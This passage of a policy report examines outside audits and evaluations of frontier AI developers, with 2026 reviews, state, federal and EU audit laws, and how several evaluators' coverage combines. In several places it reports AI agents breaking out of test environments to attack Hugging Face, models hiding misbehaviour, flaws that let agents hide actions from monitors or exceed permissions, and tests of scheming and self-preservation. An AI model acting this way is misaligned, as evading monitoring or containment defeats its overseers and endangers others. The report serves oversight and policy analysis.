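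Some readers objected to calling this an independent investigation. One commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for openness. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, has after a crash. The complaint is fair about the scope, because METR had argued on 28 July, the day before the first visit, that a thorough investigation should try to trace an agent's behaviour back to its training, but the earlier incidents in training at OpenAI were off limits.

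### METR's second exercise

METR had tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October, but it covered only Anthropic. METR asked whether the company was improving its models faster than before and how much of any speedup came from AI doing part of the research.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

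Other reasonable ways of calculating that estimate gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other reasons for caution. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Growth in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

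Readers can't check most of this. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" to go faster. This safety argument is plausible, but it also suits Anthropic commercially, and McCandlish acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive.

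The same access exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

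Anthropic's public sentence sounded more certain and more reassuring than the private one, though it was not false. The difference also affects how to read the company's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

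### What developers changed

Reviews have most clearly affected what the public knows. Without METR, outsiders would have had no independent estimate of Anthropic's acceleration and no way to learn that the company's private estimate was less certain than its public one. However, the developers agreed to these reviews and could withhold evidence, so readers can infer little about what an unwilling developer would hide, even from a review that embarrasses a developer.

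There is some evidence that developers have fixed problems found by outside reviews, but most of it comes from the developers. In the best example, METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities during a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI told them that it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but CNA reports that the two groups had not verified this. OpenAI's claim is plausible, because a company has its own reasons to repair a specific flaw once somebody has described it. An evaluator could check the claim by repeating the original tests.

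In a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year, METR found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring and security systems, though it thought they would be very hard for current models to exploit. METR's *Updates* also lists a 2025 review of OpenAI's safety experiments on the model gpt-oss, which describes METR's recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. Evaluators seem to have more practical influence when they identify a specific flaw or a badly designed test than when they warn about the direction of the whole industry, but there are few examples.

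Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 1* reports that OpenAI permanently deactivated the internal model involved in the Hugging Face attack. That happened around the end of July, when the outside researchers had barely started, so their findings can't explain it. OpenAI also paused some training in August, but by then it had its own investigation and a lot of bad press to respond to.

None of these reviews is publicly known to have delayed or changed a release. METR lists 12 sets of model evaluations that it carried out with developers between March 2023 and September 2026, some of them before release, and no developer is known to have postponed a model because of one. Developers did not necessarily ignore the results, since METR often agreed that the current risk was low, and a developer has no reason to delay a model that its evaluator considers acceptable.

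A review can influence a decision without outsiders knowing. METR was still working at Anthropic when the company decided to delay its next large training run, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies McCandlish as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the post that Jared Kaplan took up in 2024. That role gave McCandlish an unusually direct say in what followed. But neither Anthropic nor METR has publicly linked the delay to the assessment. McCandlish promised new safety measures in direct response to METR's report, though outsiders will need to see what Anthropic does before they can count this as an effect of the review.

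Government testers are even harder to judge by results, because they can report to ministers and developers without publishing. They can also lose access. Mowshowitz wrote in a heading in *AI #190* (October 2026) that the UK AI Security Institute "regains access", which implies that it had lost some.

### Would an earlier review have caught the problem?

Developers have disclosed a good deal themselves. OpenAI described the agents' message board at Black Hat, a security conference, three weeks before METR and Redwood published their report. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its own records. Before the July attack, OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents in which models tried to hide misbehaviour. So outside reviewers aren't responsible for everything the public knows, and developers deserve some credit when they share damaging information voluntarily.

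But a developer can disclose only what it has noticed, and OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents they have missed or not disclosed. Anthropic's account of its break-ins has had less outside scrutiny than OpenAI's. METR's list of publications on 23 November included no investigation of the Anthropic break-ins, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the acceleration report was separate from METR's work on hacking incidents.

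METR had anticipated part of the problem. In January 2025, its article "AI models can be dangerous before public deployment" argued that testing models before release is not an adequate way to manage their risks. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) warned in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that later models might learn to evade monitoring. It added that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI started the cybersecurity evaluation that led to the attack. The models in that evaluation included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model.

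An outside reviewer would have struggled to catch the attack as it happened. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the attack lasted only a day or two, so a team that visits for a month twice a year would probably not have been there. Even afterwards, three specialists who knew what to look for needed six days and a lot of AI help to make sense of the records.

An outside review before the evaluation might have had a much better chance of finding the weakness behind the attack. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, and a reviewer could have tested that isolation. In two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, one or two researchers found new flaws in the developer's monitoring in only three weeks. The OpenAI exercise started on 21 July, eight days after the period that METR and Redwood later investigated ended. If it had taken place in June and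 covered test environments as well as monitoring, it might have prevented the attack.

That depends on OpenAI acting on the result, and OpenAI had not stopped the evaluation in response to the warning signs of late June. An outside team could have described the danger more forcefully, but it would still have needed someone at OpenAI who understood the warning and had the authority to act on it.

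## Laws and standards for outside audits

METR and Redwood examined OpenAI in the summer of 2026 at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI chose the questions and the dates. A law can require developers to undergo outside audits. It can also set minimum qualifications for auditors, give an audit some weight in court, and send the report to a regulator who can act on it.

American lawmakers first required disclosure. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, explains that the frontier AI laws of California and New York, and parts of the EU's AI Act, generally require developers to assess their risks and publish how they manage them. Illinois also required developers to let an independent third party check this work. California then passed two laws about the auditors.

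| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A model trained with over 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | None; developers may hire a designated verifier | Anyone selling an audit of compliance with state law | No audit duty | A general-purpose model with "systemic risk", with two exceptions |
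| Auditor's qualifications | Demonstrated competence, including access to frontier safety experts | State designation for expertise | State registration | None | Relevant expertise and secure handling of information |
| Independence | No financial interest in either direction; fee can't depend on results | No dependence on the client; fee can't depend on results | No relationship likely to impair judgment; 12-month gap for the client's former staff | None | Evaluator must be independent; developer explains its choice |
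| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Verifier's yearly report to the state on its methods and funding | None; the client gets the report | Developer's own safety framework | Report to the EU's AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Loss of designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
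| Start | Audits from January 2028 | State criteria due by January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in early July 2026. It requires every large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how the developer tests its models for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. From 2028, the developer must also hire a third party once a year to check whether it has complied.

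The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

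These terms are better than most evaluators have negotiated. A developer can't delay an embarrassing report until after a launch, and it can't limit the audit to a single training run if the auditor reasonably needs more. But the access clause covers materials and doesn't mention private interviews with staff, which METR had asked for and OpenAI's November terms did not allow.

A larger weakness is that the auditor measures the company against a framework that the company wrote. The law lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. That is close to what happened at OpenAI in July 2026, so an auditor would at least have to ask about it. But the developer decides how strict to be on each subject, and it can relax the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. For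 example, after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, an auditor applying the Illinois law would have checked the company against the weaker policy.

Even the state may not see the full report. The developer can black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The copy it sends to the attorney general has the same redactions. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. However, the audit provisions don't require a developer to hand one over. In the invented case of the redacted grader, Illinois officials would probably read the same unsupported sentence as everyone else.

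The independence rule is also narrow. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a "financial interest" in each other, but the law doesn't define that term. If a court took it to mean only ownership, Accenture could perhaps audit Anthropic despite their joint business.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the attorney general enforces the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first fine would cost the smallest company that must be audited no more than 0.2% of its yearly revenue. Having to publish an auditor's list of deviations is probably the stronger incentive, especially for a publicly traded company.

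### California regulates the auditors

California's governor approved AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates people who sell audits, and SB 813 creates an optional mark of quality for some of them, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the first law. From January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs in order to comply with state law.

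To register, an auditor submits its name, any certifications, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure that refers to any standards it applies. It does not have to pass an exam, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Customers can therefore learn who the auditor is and how it says it works, but little about the quality of its audits.

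The independence rules are more substantive. A registered auditor can't take a client if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Accenture would find this wording harder to satisfy than the Illinois rule. An auditor also can't assess a system it helped design, or assign an audit to anyone who had material responsibility for the same subject at the client within the past 12 months.

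Lawmakers weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier version barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after an audit. The final version only stops individuals from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so they could start job talks with the client as soon as the audit ends.

The auditor delivers its report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it. The report must list the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in access. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead, which gives large accounting firms an easy way into the market.

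The definition of a covered audit may include some of METR's work. California already requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a review of how OpenAI monitors its agents might count as an audit of controls needed for compliance with state law. If it does, METR would have to register before carrying out another such review in 2029. The agency can adopt regulations and could clarify the definition before then.

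California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, the non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, as the source of the bill. Under the 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury called this protection a "powerful affirmative defense".

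The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no such presumption. An audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the audit to a jury, but the other side can argue that the auditor checked the wrong things.

The agency now has until January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations". It must consider their technical expertise, conflicts of interest and whether they depend on the companies they assess. The organizations can charge market rates, but their fee can't depend on the result. Each one must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and changes in its funding. Nobody has to use them, so their business will depend on whether developers, insurers or customers value the designation.

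### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Its penalties are similar to those in the Illinois law, but it doesn't require an audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the annual audit as the notable difference between the Illinois law and those of New York and California. A New York official who doubts a developer's account has to investigate it without an auditor's report to start from.

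The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they meet the AI Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but the Act also applies to companies that don't sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign, and Meta declined. The Code's safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations.

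Under the Code, the developer has both its own staff and qualified independent outsiders evaluate such a model. The outsiders mostly test the model, whereas the Illinois auditor checks the company's compliance. The European approach can reveal a dangerous ability that no framework mentions, but it is less suited to revealing that managers ignored their own procedure.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, with the developer making the initial judgment. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, a developer might use this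 second exception in good faith.

The developer includes any available reports from outside evaluators in the file it sends to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If it used no outside evaluator, it has to justify that. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers. For a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million, 200 times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation.

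### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. The accord is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism.

Companies can adopt such an agreement within weeks, while the first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away. It also brings outside audits to the attention of company boards, some of which may have neglected the subject. But a developer can interpret "independent" and "auditor" as it likes. OpenAI counts its November agreements with evaluators as meeting its commitments, and nobody has the legal authority to rule on whether they do.

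The accord might still matter in court. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the state's ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a prosecutor could try to use a broken public promise in a similar case. No court has considered the accord in this way.

### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than Illinois. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, each "very large" developer would have to retain a federally licensed verifier to continuously assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

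This would close the main gap in the Illinois law, because a verifier could find a company's framework too weak even if the company had followed it fully. It would also make the verifier's job harder, since somebody has to decide what level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, and reasonable experts disagree widely about that.

PolicyRisk's *HR 9925*, a third-party summary, gives the thresholds for a very large developer as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. The government would have to issue its licensing rules within 180 days, and could revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier misrepresented something important or lost its independence.

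Fathom (2026), which has championed the approach behind the bill, supports it but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix known weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Under the bill, a licensed verifier could report that a developer's safeguards were inadequate, and officials might have little power to act until the danger was acute.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. OpenAI has endorsed the bill's independent audits but not the rest of it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

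Developers may prefer a federal law partly because it would replace state laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents a single national standard as protection against a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress kept the bill's override of state laws but weakened its audit requirements, companies could escape the only general audit duty an American state has enacted, before anyone had carried out an audit under it.

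### The standards auditors would follow

Financial audits depend on accounting standards, which specify how a company records items such as leases and bad debts, and auditing standards, which specify how much evidence an auditor must collect before signing the audit report. Two competent auditors should therefore reach similar conclusions about the same company. Frontier AI has no settled equivalent of either set of standards, although the Illinois law requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

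AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, fills part of the second gap. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, covering the evaluator's independence, its access and what it can disclose. An evaluator can use such a standard to refuse a bad contract, or at least to show readers where the contract fell short. AEF-1 doesn't set a limit on how often a model may deceive its supervisors before a developer should withhold it.

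Evaluators also can do little to enforce a voluntary standard. If Illinois or the federal government treated AEF-1 as accepted practice, a developer that gave an evaluator as little time as SecureBio had with Astra would have to explain why to a regulator.

OpenAI released its own evaluation playbook in May 2026. Outside groups should draw on developers' experience testing their models, but an auditor that adopted a client's playbook as its standard would again be checking the client against the client's own rules. The Illinois law doesn't rank such documents, so an auditor could arguably cite either AEF-1 or a developer's playbook as best practice.

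California lawmakers considered having the state write the standards. In a version of SB 813 described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a new commission would have published a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced one for safety well beyond it. Under the final law, the agency sets criteria for who can be a verifier, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers may expose weak arguments from rival companies, but they may also all prefer easy tests.

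### Who checks the auditors

Licensing would not guarantee that auditors do careful work, so Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. Congress created that board in 2002 after the Enron scandal, replacing a system in which accounting firms reviewed each other. The board registers the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, writes auditing standards and inspects a sample of each firm's work. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine a firm or revoke its registration. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee.

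The board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 34% of the audits they examined in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. A deficiency here means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. These failures persisted after two decades of inspections, even though the auditors were well paid and had detailed standards to follow.

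The rates probably overstate the problem across the profession, because inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits. An unsupported opinion can also be correct. Without the board, investors would have no such figures.

There is some evidence that inspections improve audits. For several years, some countries refused to let the board inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. A 2016 study by the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. As in the Gujarat experiment, auditors did more honest work when someone might recheck it, though this study wasn't randomised like that one.

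KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board's inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then revised the paperwork for some of those audits. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle government charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams. An inspectorate for AI auditors would recruit from an even smaller pool and would need strict rules on staff who leave for the firms they inspected.

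No state has yet created anything like the PCAOB for AI. Under AB 1405, California's agency may investigate a registered auditor after a report of misconduct, but it has no duty to recheck a sample of audits. Complaints work poorly if only the auditor and a satisfied client know that an audit is weak. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the PCAOB model because a federal official would license and oversee verifiers.

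An inspector also needs records of the audit. The PCAOB's staff work mainly from the auditor's files, which show what evidence it collected and how it reached its opinion. Illinois lets developers restrict an AI auditor's notes and stop it from keeping copies. If a developer used those powers fully, an inspector who arrived a year later might find a signed report and almost no record of the work behind it. California requires auditors to keep for ten years the documentation needed to show the basis of their results. Illinois could do the same and still protect secrets by having the files kept on the developer's premises, under a seal that the developer can't break.

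The developer's own records matter just as much. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification. An auditor who visits once a year would depend on complete logs even more than METR and Redwood did at OpenAI.

### Does a legal duty solve the problem?

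The Illinois law ends only part of the auditor's dependence on the developer's goodwill, although supporters of these laws say they end it. A large developer can no longer refuse every audit or keep the findings entirely to itself, and the state can fine it for trying to do either. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, sets the security rules, and drafts the first redactions. The law also does not cover cases where the developer replaces the auditor partway through an audit, before there is a report to publish.

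Industry critics have called such laws premature. A lobbyist for the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AI auditing had no objective standards and that a registry without them would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. The final version of AB 1405 partly allows for this by requiring auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The Chamber had a commercial interest in the argument, but METR and Redwood's difficulties at OpenAI suggest that even skilled evaluators are still working out their methods.

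The opposite worry is that a law will lock in today's weak methods. A statute that named particular tests in 2026 could be out of date within a year, and developers would have a strong incentive to train their models to pass those tests. None of these laws names particular tests. Illinois refers to best practice in general terms, California has to review its criteria regularly, and Fathom argues that competing verifiers will keep improving their methods. But this flexibility also gives auditors a lot of freedom to choose lenient methods. As long as developers choose their auditors, competition could make this problem worse, and a licensing body would need to compare auditors' results to notice it.

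SB 813 originally promised certified developers a presumption of reasonable care, so the fear that a certificate would shield them from lawsuits was well founded. Legislators removed the presumption, and the remaining protection is modest. If Congress brought back stronger protection in exchange for mandatory audits, the quality of those audits would matter far more, because a careless audit could leave injured people without compensation.

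Box-ticking is the danger these texts do least to prevent. An Illinois auditor could confirm that a company had published its framework on time, updated it every year and named a responsible executive, even if its models were breaking out of test environments. The PCAOB's figures suggest that auditors cut corners even when inspectors examine their evidence, and Illinois has no such inspectors. But the Illinois law requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, which gives a determined auditor grounds to look further. The first reports, due in 2028, will show whether auditors tested those controls or only read the developer's description of them.

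## Gaps, overlap and rivalry when several bodies oversee one developer

By December 2026, OpenAI had leads for three kinds of catastrophic risk, a board committee and four embedded evaluators. Two government institutes and the attorneys general of California and Delaware also monitored parts of its work. These bodies took on their roles one at a time, under separate contracts and laws, and each sees only part of the company.

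### Who checks what at OpenAI

OpenAI published a plan for outside reviews in September 2026. It starts from the safety case, a structured argument that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity such as training a model. Each claim must be specific enough to test, and the case must state its assumptions and any remaining risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI expects several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases, depending on their expertise.

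The plan also covers safeguards, dangerous capabilities (in chemistry, biology, hacking and AI self-improvement) and investigations of serious incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. The agreements OpenAI announced in November deal mostly with safety cases and partly with safeguards, and other bodies cover some of the remaining areas.

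| Body | What it examines | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal leads for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement | Risks in their own field | Report to the head of safety, who reports to a research executive |
| Safety and Security Committee | In principle, any safety or security matter | Part-time directors with no publicly known staff |
| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert OpenAI's control methods, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Selected models and periods |
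| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one training run; later, OpenAI's monitoring | Only the largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring review agreed in outline |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests from the later stages of training | A handful of models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| CAISI and UK AISI | Hacking, chemistry and biology, security of agents and safeguards | Voluntary agreements |
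| State attorneys general | Compliance with state law and with the 2025 restructuring commitments | Usually act after the event |

The four embedded evaluators all examine whether OpenAI would notice a misbehaving model. Apollo asks whether the model's written reasoning would reveal the misbehavior. METR looks for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, Transluce examines the tests, and Goodfire looks inside the model. This overlap is useful because the methods differ, and there is good reason to focus on detection. CNA reports that in the summer, METR and Redwood found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to get around security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions.

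Most of the attention to dangerous capabilities comes from the internal leads, the government institutes and specialists such as SecureBio. For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests of scheming, hacking, laboratory planning and long unsupervised tasks. This kind of testing is older than embedded evaluation, but it usually happens in a short period before a launch.

Some subjects seem to have no outside evaluator. OpenAI's September plan calls for tests of how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. A containment failure led to the Hugging Face attack, yet none of the November agreements is mainly about containment. METR may cover part of this when it reviews monitoring.

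The plan also includes checking whether staff followed the conditions in a safety case. An evaluator doing that check might have examined why OpenAI's responders let the cybersecurity evaluation continue in late June. No announced agreement covers how managers handle warnings, which leaves that to the board committee and California's lawsuit.

Oversight of incidents also has gaps. METR and Redwood investigated one incident by invitation, while California's attorney general counts 80, some of which may involve companies that none of these bodies supervises. ITPro has traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" by one testing firm, Irregular. Outside testers can therefore create risks themselves, and developers that use the same firm can suffer the same failure.

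### Who sees the whole

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, has the widest view of catastrophic risk inside the company. The Safety and Security Committee comes closest to that view among bodies outside management. Transluce will send the committee a complete, unredacted version of its findings and can bring disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover oversight and disputes, so the committee may also receive the other evaluators' full reports.

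Someone still has to check whether the separate findings together support the developer's safety case. Suppose the safety case claims that a model hasn't learned to tamper with its monitors, and that the monitors would catch it if it did. One evaluator confirms the first claim on a copy of the model from September. Another confirms the second in October, using a weaker model. Both reports are correct, but nobody has tested the monitors against the stronger model that OpenAI releases in December.

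OpenAI's pilots could easily produce a mismatch like this, because the evaluators may be examining different models. Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use. An outside reader therefore couldn't combine the reports even if every evaluator did excellent work, and part-time directors would need expert help to do it.

A long list of overseers can also mislead the public. METR has had to correct the impression that it officially oversees all the leading developers and would speak up if something really concerning happened. Evaluators might make a similar mistake about each other. If Apollo believes METR is checking a training run, but METR believes its agreement doesn't cover the run, neither will raise the alarm.

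### What more evaluators can add

The main argument for having several bodies is that they make different mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says outside assessors can use other methods to check whether a safety conclusion still holds. They can also supply expertise the developer lacks. Several evaluators are harder to capture than one, because a developer that wins over one still has to worry about what the others publish.

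Using several independent evaluators can make finding a serious flaw in a model much more likely. In an example with invented numbers, any evaluator with full access has a 0.4 chance of finding the flaw. If three evaluators work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the chance that at least one finds it is 0.784, nearly twice the chance for a single evaluator.

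Now suppose the developer chooses what the three evaluators see, and half the time its choice hides the flaw from all of them. The chance that they find the flaw falls to 0.5 × 0.784 = 0.392, slightly below that of one evaluator with full access.

| Arrangement | Chance that somebody finds the flaw |
| --- | --- |
| One evaluator, full access | 0.4 |
| Three independent evaluators, full access | 0.784 |
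| Three evaluators, full access, two of whom always miss the same flaws | 0.64 |
| One evaluator, flaw hidden half the time | 0.2 |
| Three independent evaluators, flaw hidden half the time | 0.392 |
| Any number of evaluators, flaw hidden half the time | Less than 0.5 |

Three evaluators with restricted access are still much better than one with the same restriction. But even a hundred couldn't exceed 0.5, because none of them can find a flaw that isn't in the material they receive. This can happen without anyone hiding the flaw, for example if a company opens the training run it considers most important and the flaw is in another one.

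OpenAI's evaluators are unlikely to be fully independent in this sense. They recruit from the same small community, and several may use similar AI tools to read many transcripts. The example also assumes that all three evaluators look for the same flaw. Where OpenAI has divided the subjects between them, only one may be looking for it, and the chance of finding it is again 0.4. A developer with a fixed number of evaluators has to choose between covering more subjects and checking the most dangerous ones more than once.

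### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

A developer's rivals have the skilled staff and computing power that independent evaluators are short of, and also have a reason to look hard for faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI called this the first joint evaluation of its kind.

OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's models gave priority to the right instructions, resisted jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), made things up, or schemed. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily), whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine oversight.

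Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were overall as well aligned as its own models or better. It saw some concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. Both companies' models were somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models handled conflicting instructions and recognised their own uncertainty well, but did less well against jailbreaks. On scheming, they did especially well or especially badly depending on the test.

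The result for o3 and o4-mini is fairly credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise them. But the two companies knew they were about to publish results on each other's models, which could have encouraged both to soften their criticism. There is no public evidence that they did, and both published some unfavourable findings.

The exercise had several limitations. Both companies switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, so the results describe the models' trained behaviour more than what customers would experience. By the time the companies published the results, both had released newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Tests of released models also can't show what happens during training or internal use, where many of the 2026 incidents began.

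It would be hard to extend the method that far, because a developer that worries about METR carrying secrets to a rival is unlikely to show that rival its training code. But two companies could run this kind of exercise on every major release without revealing much, and the results would help show whether their own tests had missed something.

### How much rivalry there is

Evaluators could compete for access, money and staff. Unequal access is well documented, and Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each group. These differences give evaluators a reason to compete, but no public evidence shows that any of them has offered a developer easier treatment to get ahead of another.

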